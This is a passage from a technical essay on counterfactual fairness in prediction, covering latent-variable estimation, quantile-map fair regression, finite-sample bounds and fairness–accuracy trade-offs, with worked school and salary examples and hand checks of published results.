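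Suppose V is standard normal in both groups, but people in group 0 apply if V is above 0, while people in group 1 face obstacles and apply only if V is above 1. The average V among applicants is then 0.80 in group 0 and 1.53 in group 1. A model that gives V the same distribution among applicants from both groups erases group 1's real advantage of 0.73. Fawkes and colleagues make a similar point about an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who reaches law school anyway is probably exceptional, but the model would treat them like an average applicant without the disability.

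Fawkes and colleagues assume a population in which birth sex is as good as random. They prove that independence still holds after selection into the dataset if and only if changing sex would multiply everyone's chance of being selected by the same factor. They consider the starting assumption much less plausible for race. *FairPFN* (2025) notes a related restriction in the original framework, which treats protected attributes as exogenous and so rules out hidden common causes of those attributes and the outcome.

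The problem is especially clear in another application by Kusner and colleagues, which uses data on 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. Their model includes a latent "criminality" independent of race, though they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for it. If officers stop men of one race on weaker suspicion, the men they stop will differ by race in that latent variable even if the populations do not.

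Selection does not necessarily rule out conditional parity, but the analyst then needs another way to determine the average of V in each group, such as a measurement that S does not affect.

### Neural causal models and uncertain graphs

Some recent work makes the equations more flexible. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses one neural network to generate X from S and the exogenous variables, and another to sample those variables from their posterior given X and S. Unlike many earlier methods, this one does not require X and S to determine the exogenous variables exactly.

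It also imposes a consistency condition. If the model sets everyone's S to s′, the counterfactual features must have the same distribution as the features observed in group s′. This condition catches some errors in the posterior, but both the plus and minus models of the school satisfy it. To choose among the remaining models, Kher and colleagues can add a preference for counterfactuals close to the observed features. In the original school example, changing groups moves a score by 10 points on average in the plus model and 10.8 in the minus model, so this preference would favour the plus model. The preference is a convention for choosing a coupling, so that result isn't evidence that outspoken girls receive the same treatment as outspoken boys.

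For fairness, they compare whole distributions of predictions instead of averages. On synthetic insurance data and on the crime data, they report a better balance of fairness and accuracy than an earlier adversarial method achieves.

Other work concerns uncertainty about the causal graph. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, resample the data many times, run an algorithm that searches for causal graphs, and fit a model to every graph it finds. They then report how an audit's result varies. In a synthetic test with a yes/no classifier, they counted how many negative decisions became positive when S changed:

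| Restriction on the graph | Decisions that change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| Other features cannot cause S | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| S cannot affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

The last two intervals are both fairly narrow, but they contradict each other. A narrow interval shows that the answer is stable given the restriction, which may be wrong. The method also assumes that there are no hidden variables, so it cannot recover V.

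*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) requires less detail. It learns causal relations between clusters of variables and uses them to enforce interventional fairness. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) seeks bounds on counterfactual effects when the observed variables are discrete. Bounds are useful when an auditor cannot justify a single set of equations, but they may be too wide to support a conclusion.

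### Checks on an estimate of V

No single test can validate an estimate of V, but the following checks catch different errors.

1. **Remove the outcome.** Estimate V again using only information available at prediction time. If accuracy drops sharply, the earlier result probably depended on the answer.
2. **Try to predict S from V.** Use posterior draws as well as posterior means, and compare spreads as well as averages. If only the means reveal S, the features may simply be more informative in one group. If the draws reveal it too, either the model is wrong or V is not independent of S.
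3. **Look for empty comparisons.** Count the members of each group at each level of V. Where one group is missing, the data cannot support a comparison.
4. **Recover a known V.** Simulate people from the fitted model, estimate their V from their features, and compare the errors by group.
5. **Test the equations.** In the law-school model, GPA and FYA should have the same covariance within every group, and prediction errors should not fall below the model's own noise.
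6. **Use a measure held back from the estimation.** An anonymously marked test might serve. Its results should rise with V in both groups, which would expose an estimate that reverses ability in one of them.
7. **Vary what the data cannot settle.** Shift the average of V in one group, allow correlated errors, and try other plausible graphs. Report how far individual predictions move each time.

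## Constructing a predictor that uses the protected attribute

An analyst who has a causal model and an estimate of V must still turn the best unconstrained prediction f⋆ into a fair one. In one special case, ordinary regression with S as an input is already fair. That case also shows what the analyst must correct in all the others.

### When ordinary regression needs no correction

Kusner and colleagues prove the result for a linear version of the car insurance example, in which

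X = αS + βV,  Y = γV,

and all the coefficients are nonzero. A regression of Y on X alone has the slope

λ = βγσ_V² / (α²σ_S² + β²σ_V²),

where σ_V² and σ_S² are the variances of V and S. Changing S from 0 to 1 changes X by α and the prediction by λα, so this predictor is unfair. With α = β = γ = 1, σ_V² = 1 and two equal groups, λ is 0.8, as in the earlier calculation for red cars.

Now add S to the regression. Since V = (X − αS)/β,

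Y = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)S.

This formula fits the data perfectly, so least squares finds these coefficients. When S changes from 0 to 1, the first term changes by αγ/β because X changes, and the second term cancels that change, so the prediction stays at γV.

No predictor that always rises with X can be fair here, because changing S always changes X. Kusner and colleagues say the same of every non-constant predictor based on X alone, which is slightly too strong. If α = 1, the predictor sin(2πX) takes the same value at X and X + 1, so it is fair, though useless.

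The regression is fair only because S has no effect on Y. Two further examples from Kusner and colleagues show what happens when it does have one. In the first, a city predicts arrests from the neighbourhood where people live. Segregated housing makes the neighbourhood X depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, so X affects Y directly:

Y = γV + θX = (θ + γ/β)X − (αγ/β)S = (γ + βθ)V + αθS.

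In the other example, a university predicts how successful its graduates will be. Gender affects their academic record X and, through discrimination, their later success:

Y = γV + ηS = (γ/β)X + (η − αγ/β)S.

The regression on X and S again fits perfectly, so its predictions change by αθ in the city and by η at the university when S changes from 0 to 1. Kusner and colleagues report these two terms correctly, but their coefficients on V are wrong. They give γ − α²θσ_S²/(βσ_V²) for the city and γ − αησ_S²/(βσ_V²) for the university, whereas substitution gives γ + βθ and γ, respectively. Their conclusion still holds because it depends only on the terms in S.

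The fair case also depends on the features being equally noisy in both groups. Suppose X = αS + βV + ε, where V and ε are normal. If ε has the same variance in both groups, the best prediction is a multiple of X − αS, which equals βV + ε. This prediction is fair whether the analyst replays or re-samples ε. If X is noisier in one group, the best prediction for that group stays closer to the average, so people in different groups with the same V and ε receive different predictions.

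Suppose that red cars do cause accidents, with α = β = γ = 1 and θ = 0.5. The unconstrained price is 1.5V + 0.5S, which is 0.5 higher for a driver in group 1. A fair price must be the same in both worlds, and with groups of equal size the most accurate fair price is halfway between the two, 1.5V + 0.25. Three constructions lead to this price, but they give different results when the features contain noise, as they do in the school example.

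### Predicting from V alone

The simplest construction is the latent-only predictor, which outputs E[Y | V = v], the average outcome among everyone with the same V. It satisfies both the replayed and the re-sampled constraints if the analyst can recover V exactly. Its excess risk is the average variance of f⋆ among people with the same V, because it gives them all the same prediction.

In the school example, all students have the same V, so everyone receives 65. The excess risk is 45.83. Of this, 25 comes from the ten-point gap between the groups' average scores, and 20.83 from the spread of scores within the groups.

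A school that regards ε purely as luck should not mind losing that second part. If ε also contains traits such as diligence, the predictor discards useful information, and the other two constructions keep some of it.

### Averaging a person's predictions across worlds

Under replay, a fair predictor must give the same value c in both of a person's worlds. Let f₀⋆ and f₁⋆ be the person's unconstrained predictions in groups 0 and 1, and let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population. Since S is independent of V and ε, people with this V and ε fall into the two groups in the proportions p₀ and p₁, and the expected squared departure from f⋆ is

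p₀(f₀⋆ − c)² + p₁(f₁⋆ − c)².

The best choice is c = p₀f₀⋆ + p₁f₁⋆, and the departure is then p₀p₁(f₀⋆ − f₁⋆)². This is the main theorem of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*: the most accurate predictor that satisfies replay is the weighted average of a person's factual and counterfactual predictions, and its excess risk is

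p₀p₁ E[(f₀⋆ − f₁⋆)²].

The theorem assumes that X and S determine the exogenous variables exactly. Each person then has a single counterfactual counterpart in the other group.

In the plus model, the student in group 0 with a score of 75 has a counterfactual score of 62.5 and a fair prediction of 68.75. In the minus model, the same student has a counterfactual score of 57.5 and a fair prediction of 66.25. The excess risk is 27.08 in the plus model and 43.75 in the minus model.

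If the counterfactuals are correct, the method can also make any existing predictor satisfy replay, however inaccurate it is, by averaging its predictions over a person's two worlds. A school could therefore use the method on a model it had bought and could not retrain.

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, average earlier, before training the predictor. They combine a person's factual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function (one whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs), such as the mean, and train the predictor on the result and the inferred exogenous variables. With the mean, the student's 75 in one world and 62.5 in the other both become 68.75, so any predictor trained on these inputs gives the student the same prediction in both worlds.

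Zuo and colleagues state that every such predictor is perfectly fair. This is true if the features and group determine the exogenous variables. When they do not, the method draws a value from the posterior, and the guarantee holds only if the same draw is used in the actual and counterfactual worlds. A new draw based on the counterfactual features can have a different distribution. In the earlier example, where X is V + ε in group 0 and V − ε in group 1, draws of V for a person in group 0 with X = 2 would average 1, while new draws for the same person in group 1 would average 0.

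Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which averages predictions, with the representation of Zuo and colleagues and a predictor that uses only the exogenous variables. They generated data from linear and cubic equations and gave every method the true counterfactuals and exogenous variables. All three methods were fair, and averaging had the lowest error. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but it cannot show that the other two methods are inherently less accurate. The weighted average equals the expected outcome given the exogenous variables, which all three methods can represent. With enough data and a flexible enough regression, the three methods would converge on the same predictor, so the difference in error must come from how easily a nearest-neighbour regression learned it from each set of inputs.

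Zhou and colleagues then added noise to the counterfactuals. Every method became less fair and less accurate, but averaging the predictions remained the best. They traced part of the decline in averaging to the base predictor, which must predict at estimated counterfactual points that may not resemble its training data. They therefore add those points to the training data, each with its original outcome. The school would enter the student with 75 in group 0 a second time, with 62.5 in group 1 and the same grade for next year. If the counterfactuals are correct, a regression on the enlarged data also converges to the weighted average.

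These results concern small errors in the counterfactuals, but a wrong coupling is a large error. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average change in a person's prediction across worlds is at most Lδ, where δ is the largest error in any counterfactual and L limits how fast the base predictor changes with the features. In the school example, L is 1. If the school assumes the plus model when the minus model is true, it pairs a student in group 1 who scored 65 with a score of 80 in group 0 instead of the correct 60. So δ is 20, and the theorem guarantees only an average change of at most 20 points. The actual average change is 7.5 points.

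Averaging can also produce fair ranges. Conformal prediction reports a set of plausible outcomes, and calibrates it on past cases so that it contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. It needs a measure of how badly a candidate outcome y fits a person, such as the distance between y and the prediction. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* computes this measure in each of the person's worlds and combines the results with a symmetric function. The student above has predictions of 75 and 62.5. If the school accepts grades with a combined distance of at most 8, the set depends on the function:

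| Function | Grades in the set |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the two distances | 67 to 70.5 |
| Mean | 60.75 to 76.75 |
| Minimum | 54.5 to 83 |

In practice, calibration gives a larger limit for the maximum and a smaller one for the minimum, which offsets some of the difference. The set is identical in both worlds, again assuming that X and S reveal the exogenous variables. Unlike the weighted average, the set does not require the groups' shares of the population.

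### Matching ranks across groups

The re-sampled constraint requires only conditional parity, so at each value of V the analyst can choose the distribution of predictions that the groups share and how to assign those predictions to people.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) solved this problem for marginal demographic parity in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. They note that Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently reached a similar result that also covers predictions with several components. Generali Lince and colleagues apply the solution separately at each value of V. For a fixed v, let w_s be group s's share of the population. Let F_s(t) be the proportion of people in group s with V = v whose f⋆ is at most t, and let Q_s(u) be the value of f⋆ at rank u among those people, where u runs from 0 to 1. The construction takes four steps.

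1. **Choose a candidate distribution.** Write q(u) for its value at rank u. To give every group this distribution, the predictor has to move each person's f⋆ to some new value.
2. **Keep everyone's rank.** Suppose two people in a group have f⋆ equal to a and b, with a < b, and the predictor has to give them the values c and d, with c < d. Keeping their order costs (a − c)² + (b − d)². Reversing it costs 2(b − a)(d − c) more. The cheapest assignment therefore preserves ranks throughout the group, and its mean squared movement is the average of (Q_s(u) − q(u))² over all ranks. The square root of this is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two distributions.
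3. **Find the cheapest common distribution.** The total cost is the sum over groups of w_s(Q_s(u) − q(u))², averaged over ranks. At each rank the weighted mean of the groups' values, q⋆(u) = Σ_s w_s Q_s(u), minimises it. Every Q_s rises with u, so q⋆ does too and describes a genuine distribution, which is the barycentre of the groups' distributions.
4. **Read off the prediction.** Find the person's rank within their own group among people with the same V, and return the barycentre's value at that rank:

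f₀(x, s) = q⋆(F_s(f⋆(x, s))).

A score of 75 in group 0 and a score of 62.5 in group 1 are each higher than three quarters of the scores in their own group. The barycentre's value at that rank is (75 + 62.5)/2, so both students receive 68.75.

The derivation also gives the cost. Any fair predictor must move each group's distribution to a common one, and it cannot do so for less than the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. The map achieves this minimum at every V, so

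R(f₀) = U(f⋆).

Here R is the excess risk and U is the conditional unfairness measure from the synthetic tests described earlier. Removing the unfairness completely therefore adds an excess risk equal to the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor. Generali Lince and colleagues state only that R(f₀) is at most U(f⋆) in their main text, but the proof in their appendix establishes equality. For two groups, the excess risk at each V is w₀w₁ times the squared distance between their distributions. In the school example, this is (10 + 5z)²/4 at standing z, which averages 27.08 over standings from −1 to 1.

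Ranks are well defined only if no two people have the same f⋆. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. Once the school has a base predictor, their correction requires no outcomes, so the school could estimate the ranks from students whose later grades it does not yet know. The next section discusses how many students the school needs.

With two groups, the quantile map, like the average under replay, gives weight w_s to the person's own f⋆ and 1 − w_s to a partner's. Under replay the causal equations determine the partner, whereas the quantile map uses whoever has the same rank in the other group. The two predictors are the same when changing S would preserve everyone's rank, as in the plus model. Otherwise the quantile map is at least as accurate, because every predictor that satisfies the replay constraint also satisfies the re-sampled one.

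Because of the weights, predictions for small groups move further than predictions for large ones. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate their result with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the staff, and at some rank the market salary is 40,000 for the minority and 50,000 for the majority. The fair salary is 49,000 for both. Chzhen and colleagues compare one person from each group and find an extra cost to the employer. Here that cost is 8,000, because the minority employee gains 9,000 and the majority employee loses 1,000. But there are nine majority employees for every minority employee, so the total wage bill does not change. The same holds at every rank, so the map leaves the population's average prediction unchanged.

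### What each requirement costs the school

The table gives the most accurate predictor under each requirement in the original school example, where z is a student's standing within their own group.

| Requirement | Prediction in group 0 | Prediction in group 1 | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 + 10z | 60 + 5z | 0 |
| Equal averages | 65 + 10z | 65 + 5z | 25 |
| Re-sampled noise | 65 + 7.5z | 65 + 7.5z | 27.08 |
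| Replayed noise, plus model | 65 + 7.5z | 65 + 7.5z | 27.08 |
| Replayed noise, minus model | 65 + 2.5z | 65 − 2.5z | 43.75 |
| Latent-only | 65 | 65 | 45.83 |

Almost all the error added by the re-sampled constraint comes from making the averages equal. Matching the spreads as well adds only 2.08, so a school that has already accepted equal averages has little reason, on grounds of accuracy, not to match the spreads too.

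Replay reduces accuracy much more in the minus model. The school's predictions are only slightly more accurate than giving everyone 65, and in group 1 they fall as the score rises. If the worlds share only part of their noise, the prediction must be constant, and the loss of accuracy is the full 45.83.

The quantile map's advantage over the latent-only predictor equals the average variance of the map's predictions among people with the same V. In the school example, this is 7.5²/3 = 18.75, the difference between 45.83 and 27.08. When the features contain little noise, the two predictors are nearly the same, and the latent-only one is simpler to explain.

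Ignoring V would slightly reduce the loss from enforcing fairness. In the version of the school example where ability V is 1 or −1 and adds or subtracts 5 points from the score, the school might know each student's V. The quantile map conditional on V then still has a loss of 27.08, while a map that enforces only marginal parity has a loss of 26.04. But for a less able student with the highest possible noise, ε = 1, the marginal map predicts 70 in group 0 and 65 in group 1, whereas the conditional map predicts 67.5 in either group.

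Excess risk measures the distance from f⋆, which predicts the grades that the school will record. If biased marking produces the ten-point gap, and will produce it again next year, then 25 points of excess risk reflect the bias that the school set out to remove. Kusner and colleagues take this view when they describe the removal of historical biases from Y as a by-product of fair prediction. A school should therefore decide what the recorded grades measure before it uses the table to judge whether fairness justifies the excess risk.

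The quantile map is the natural default for the re-sampled constraint because it is the most accurate option. If ranks would carry over between groups, it also satisfies the replayed constraint. The latent-only predictor is better when the school can recover V well and regards everything else as luck. Averaging across worlds is worthwhile mainly when the school can defend a coupling that does not preserve ranks and accepts its effect on the predictions.

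### The synthetic experiment, checked by hand

Generali Lince and colleagues also tested the quantile map with the true V on the synthetic data described earlier, which are simple enough to work out the right answers without a computer. V is uniform between 0 and 1, and two equal groups have S′ = 1 and S′ = −1. The feature and the outcome are

X = S′V + ε,  Y = X + ε_Y,

where ε is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and ε_Y between −0.01 and 0.01. The predictor also sees V. They used 1,000 people to fit the predictors and 10,000 to test them.

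The best unconstrained prediction is X. Among people with the same V, X is spread evenly around V in one group and around −V in the other, with the same width in both. The correct results follow almost immediately from this.

- **Quantile map.** Averaging the two distributions at each rank removes V and leaves ε. The prediction differs from X by V in either direction, so the mean squared error is E[V²] = 1/3.
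- **Latent-only.** The two groups' averages, V and −V, cancel, so this predictor gives everyone 0. Its mean squared error is the whole variance of X, 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12.
- **Marginal parity.** The groups' overall distributions have the same shape, with averages of 0.5 and −0.5. The map shifts each by 0.5, for a mean squared error of 1/4. At a given V, the groups' average predictions are then V − 0.5 and 0.5 − V, so the conditional unfairness is E[(V − 0.5)²] = 1/12.

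The small noise ε_Y hardly changes these errors. The table compares their square roots with the reported figures.

| Predictor | Error by hand | Error reported | Conditional unfairness by hand | Conditional unfairness reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.006 | 0.0058 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.3303 |
| Marginal parity | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.4946 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 0.0833 |
| Quantile map | √(1/3) = 0.577 | 0.5853 | 0 | 0.0005 |
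| Latent-only | √(5/12) = 0.645 | 0.6416 | 0 | 0.0000 |

Apart from rounding, the reported errors are all within about 1.5% of the calculated ones, which is good evidence that the method works as derived when V is known. The main text of the paper divides the errors by the unconstrained error, which makes them look far more dramatic, at 101 for the quantile map and 111 for the latent-only predictor. Those ratios are large mostly because the experimenters added so little noise to Y.

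Generali Lince and colleagues say they designed the data to expose the information that a latent-only predictor loses. Here that predictor loses all of the information in V, because V raises the outcome in one group exactly as much as it lowers it in the other. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much accuracy the quantile map would gain where ability helps everyone. Generali Lince and colleagues also write that the separation between the groups guarantees poor accuracy for methods that enforce marginal parity, but in their results marginal parity has the lowest error of the three fair methods. This is to be expected, because conditional parity implies marginal parity here, and a stricter constraint cannot allow a more accurate optimum.

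In this experiment the quantile map predicts only ε, which is more troubling than its error. The re-sampled constraint permits this, but the map then ranks people entirely by the kind of chance variation that re-sampling was meant to average out, regardless of their ability. A school should therefore examine what remains in its predictions after the correction, especially if V has opposite effects in different groups.

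### Using S when making a prediction

Both averaging and the quantile map need to know the student's group at prediction time. The same score can lead to very different results for students in different groups. In the original school example, a score of 62 becomes 59 in group 0 and 68 in group 1. This is how the correction works, but to a student it looks like a nine-point difference based only on group membership. Loftus and colleagues warn that differential treatment is illegal in some cases, and this warning applies directly to such a map, even though its purpose is fairness.

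The latent-only predictor uses S only to infer V. If the school can measure V in a way that S does not affect, perhaps with an anonymously marked test, it can make the prediction without knowing the student's group. In the school example, the latent-only predictor's squared error is 18.75 higher than the quantile map's. The quantile map needs S, because without it the school could not tell whether a score of 62 is low for group 0 or fairly high for group 1.

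## Fitting on finite data and allowing some unfairness

The quantile map requires the distribution of predictions in each group at every value of V. A school has only a sample, and if V is continuous, no two students in it share the same V. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore group people with similar V, and prove bounds on the unfairness and error that this approximation causes.

### The algorithm

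The algorithm starts from any trained predictor and a sample of n people whose features, group and V are known. V runs from 0 to 1.

1. Cut the range of V into L intervals of equal width.
2. Within each interval, collect each group's predictions and compute their quantiles.
3. Average the groups' quantiles at each rank, weighting each group by its share of the sample.
4. For a new person, find the interval that contains their V and the rank of their prediction among their own group's predictions there. Return the averaged quantile at that rank.

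Like the exact map, the procedure needs no retraining and no outcomes, although the school may have needed outcomes to fit the model that recovers V. Sorting takes most of the computing time, and processing data for a million people took about ten seconds in the paper's test.

Errors in the ranks matter more for fairness than errors in the averaged quantiles. An error in one group's ranks favours one group over another, but everyone in an interval receives a value from the same averaged quantiles, so errors there only make predictions less accurate. Generali Lince and colleagues estimate ranks from half the people in each cell (one group in one interval) and quantiles from the other half, and they call this separation crucial to the proof. The split seems unnecessary for scoring new people, whose predictions are independent of both halves. Using everyone for both estimates would make the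 ranks more precise.

### Choosing the number of intervals

Wide intervals combine people with different values of V. In the synthetic data, V has opposite effects in the two groups, so the correction produces roughly ε + (V − c) in one group and ε − (V − c) in the other, where c is the midpoint of the interval. The groups match on average over the interval, but not at values of V other than c.

Narrow intervals hold few people, so the estimated ranks are unreliable. With 333 people in a cell, the estimated rank of a student at the 75th percentile has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. In the original school example, an error of that size moves the fair prediction by about 0.4 points. With 10 people, the minimum the paper typically uses, an error of one standard error moves it by about 2 points.

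The paper's rule for balancing the two errors is

L* = ⌊(8 L_cdf² n / (K log 2Kn))^(1/3)⌋,

where K is the number of groups, log is the natural logarithm and ⌊·⌋ rounds down. L_cdf limits how fast the predictions change with V. If L_cdf = 1, moving V from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the share of a group's predictions below any threshold by at most 10 percentage points. With L_cdf = 1, two equal groups and n = 10,000, the rule gives 15 intervals, with about 333 people per group in each.

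The analyst has to estimate L_cdf, but the estimate can be rough. An estimate ten times too high would give 72 intervals here and roughly double the sampling error, while one ten times too low would give 3 intervals and make the error from mixing unlike people about five times larger, so overestimating is safer. In the synthetic test, fairness deteriorated only when the estimate was off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

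Equal-width intervals also require V to be spread evenly. The paper's autoencoder estimates of V are only rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which can leave the end intervals nearly empty. Replacing each person's V with its rank in the whole sample would avoid this.

### The upper and lower bounds

The guarantees assume that V is known exactly, and that the trained predictor's outputs lie between −M and M, contain no ties and have a finite L_cdf. The unfairness U of the fitted predictor then satisfies, with high probability and for large enough n,

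U ≤ C (log n / n)^(1/3), where C = 40M² (L_cdf K log 2K)^(1/3).

The proof adds the two errors. Mixing people within an interval contributes at most 16M²L_cdf/L. The proof bounds the sampling error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which implies that an observed cumulative distribution from N people is usually within about 1/√N of the true one at every threshold. Each cell holds about n/(KL) people, so sampling error contributes a multiple of M²√(KL/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Setting L to L* roughly minimises the sum and makes both errors of order n^(−1/3).

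The risk bound has the same rate. Let R(f₀ᵇ) be the excess risk of the exact quantile map applied to the trained predictor. For any λ > 0, the fitted predictor's excess risk is at most

(1 + λ)R(f₀ᵇ) + C′(1 + 1/λ)(log n / n)^(1/3),

where C′ has 100 in place of 40. The proof separates the error of the exact map from the error of estimating it. One step is wrong as printed, because it replaces the probability that an estimated rank differs from the true one by the square of the largest rank error, although the two ranks almost always differ a little. A correct version raises the 100 to about 150 and leaves the rate unchanged. The term R(f₀ᵇ) also includes any inaccuracy in the trained predictor, so a poor model stays poor after the correction.

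The paper proves that no algorithm can beat n^(−1/3) in the worst case, by constructing a problem that is hard for every method. In this problem, predictions fall into a low range and a high range with a gap between them. In one group, half the people are in each range at every value of V. In the other, the share in the high range is slightly above or below one half, and the direction varies unpredictably across J slices of V. A method that gets the direction wrong in a slice puts some people on the wrong side of a gap.

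These deviations can be no larger than about 1/J, or the predictions would change too fast with V. They must also stay below about √(J/n), or their direction could be detected from the sample. Both limits are of order n^(−1/3) when J is of order n^(1/3). The mean squared error is then also of order n^(−1/3), because the predictions for a small share of people are off by a fixed distance.

This lower bound concerns the distance from the best fair predictor. Fairness alone requires no data, since a constant prediction is perfectly fair. A corollary extends the bound to the excess risk of nearly fair predictors, but its proof assumes that the average of two nearly fair predictors is also nearly fair. This assumption fails in the school example. Predicting 65 + 7.5z in both groups satisfies the re-sampled constraint, and so does reversing the ranks in group 1 by predicting 65 − 7.5z there. The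 average of these two predictors violates the constraint, because it gives 65 to everyone in group 1 while predictions in group 0 still vary. The main lower bound does not depend on this assumption.

### How much the guarantee is worth

For predictions between −1 and 1, unfairness cannot exceed 1. The table gives the bound for two equal groups and L_cdf = 1.

| People in the sample | Intervals | People per group in each interval | Bound on unfairness |
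|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 71 | 10.7 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 333 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 1,613 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 | 7,812 | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 131 | 38,168 | 0.66 |

The bound is uninformative until n reaches about 2.6 million. Most schools, lenders and insurers have less data than that, so they can use the theorem to guide their choice of L but not to certify the result.

Actual unfairness is much lower than the bound. Generali Lince and colleagues report that it fell below 0.00001 in a synthetic test with about 2,000 people, but that figure is hard to believe. On their main synthetic data, with L intervals and N people per cell, mixing within intervals adds about 1/(12L²) to the unfairness and sampling error adds about 1/(12N). With 2,000 people, the rule gives 9 intervals and 111 people per cell, for a total near 0.002. Even with a single interval, sampling error alone would add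 about 0.00008. The paper reports about 0.0005 in its other synthetic tests, which is more plausible but still looks low. Whichever figure is right, the bound is thousands of times larger.

The difference arises because the proof must cover predictions with gaps between them, where a small error in rank can change someone's prediction a lot. If predictions are spread without gaps, a small error in rank causes only a small error in the prediction, and squaring makes it smaller still. Unfairness then falls roughly as n^(−2/3). The best number of intervals still grows as n^(1/3), so the rule for L* remains sensible.

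On the law-school data, with V inferred from the structural model, the algorithm reduced unfairness to 0.9% of the unconstrained level and raised the root mean squared error by 5.4%. Marginal parity left 8.8% of the unfairness, with almost the same error. These results also have the problem that the estimate of V uses the grade to be predicted. The algorithm also worked on random forests and boosted trees, which may not satisfy the smoothness assumptions, though this test covered only one dataset.

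A further test used three, five and ten groups, and unfairness stayed near zero. But V had the same effect in every group, so marginal parity already ensured fairness at each value of V. The test shows that the algorithm can handle ten groups, but it gives no evidence that conditioning on V helped.

### When a group is small

In the synthetic data, unfairness rose sharply once the smaller group fell below about 5% of the sample. The number of people in the group matters more than the percentage. If this test used 1,000 people for fitting, as the main one did, 5% is 50 people, or about 7 in each interval. A group with the same share of a million-person sample would not cause this problem.

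The rule for L* depends on the total sample size and ignores the groups' shares, so it doesn't protect small groups. With 10,000 people and a 5% minority, it gives 15 intervals, leaving about 33 minority members in each. The theorem then allows a 46% chance that its bound fails, and if the minority's share is below about 4%, it guarantees nothing. An analyst should therefore choose L from the size of the smallest group and accept wider intervals.

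Summary figures can hide the problem. Average error falls as the minority shrinks, because the common distribution moves towards the majority's and most people's predictions barely change. The unfairness measure also gives small groups little weight. For two groups, it multiplies the squared distance between their predictions by the product of their shares, w₀w₁, which is 0.25 when the groups are equal and 0.0475 when one has 5% of the people. The same gap in predictions therefore counts as about a fifth as much unfairness in the second case.

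Analysts can choose other weights, as Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) discuss in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*. In the earlier example with market salaries of 40,000 and 50,000, weighting by share gave both groups 49,000. Equal weights give 45,000, and weights inversely proportional to share give 41,000. Giving a small group more weight increases the effect of its poorly estimated quantiles on everybody's predictions.

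### Removing only part of the unfairness

A school may decide to remove some of the unfairness and keep some of the accuracy. Chzhen and Schreuder worked out the best way to do this for demographic parity, and Generali Lince and colleagues extended the result to parity at each V. For a chosen α between 0 and 1, the most accurate predictor with at most a fraction α of the original unfairness is

f_α = √α f⋆ + (1 − √α) f₀,

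where f₀ is the exact quantile map. If U is the unfairness of f⋆, the mixture has unfairness αU and excess risk (1 − √α)²U.

The formula follows from the triangle inequality. The square root of U measures how far the groups' original distributions are from a common one. The square root of a predictor's excess risk is at least the distance it moves these distributions, and the square root of its remaining unfairness is the distance left. These two roots therefore add up to at least √U, and to exactly √U for the mixture. Generali Lince and colleagues print this condition with squared distances, which do not add up in this way, but their formula is correct.

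In the original school example, U is 27.08. With α = 0.25, the student in group 1 who scored 62.5 receives 65.625, the midpoint between 62.5 and the fair prediction of 68.75. Unfairness and excess risk are then both 6.77.

| α | Prediction for a score of 62.5 in group 1 | Share of the gap between equally ranked students that remains | Unfairness | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.75 | 0% | 0 | 27.08 |
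| 0.04 | 67.50 | 20% | 1.08 | 17.33 |
| 0.25 | 65.625 | 50% | 6.77 | 6.77 |
| 0.5 | 64.33 | 71% | 13.54 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 62.50 | 100% | 27.08 | 0 |

Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise that halving the unfairness adds only about 8.5% of the excess risk that full fairness would add. But unfairness is a squared quantity, so halving it still leaves 71% of the gap between equally ranked students. A difference of 12.5 points becomes 8.8.

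They prefer this measure to the largest gap between cumulative distributions because it depends on the size of a disparity. If an insurer doubles every price, the difference between groups doubles and the unfairness quadruples, but the largest gap between the cumulative distributions stays the same. Expressing the limit as a fraction of the original unfairness makes α easier to interpret, but the same α permits more unfairness when the original predictor was more unfair.

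### Meeting a fixed budget

A regulator might instead set an absolute limit B on unfairness. If the school knew U, it could choose α = B/U. Generali Lince and colleagues allow for estimation error by choosing

α = min{1, [(B − δ)/(2Û)]²},

where Û is the estimated unfairness of the trained predictor and δ is the upper bound from their theorem. The proof again treats unfairness as convex under averaging. That is safe here, because within each group and interval the corrected prediction never falls as the original one rises.

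Even with unlimited data, the rule removes much more unfairness than the budget requires. Suppose δ is 0, Û is exactly 27.08 and the budget is 6.77. The school could meet the budget with α = 0.25, but the rule gives α = 1/64. Unfairness falls to 0.42, a sixteenth of the budget, and the excess risk is 20.7, compared with 6.77 at α = 0.25. If the budget equalled the original unfairness, no correction would be necessary, but the rule would still remove three quarters of the unfairness.

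The rule is unusable with realistic sample sizes. The school's predictions span 25 points, so centring them gives M = 12.5. If L_cdf were 1, the school would need a sample of about 54 billion students to bring δ down to 6.77.

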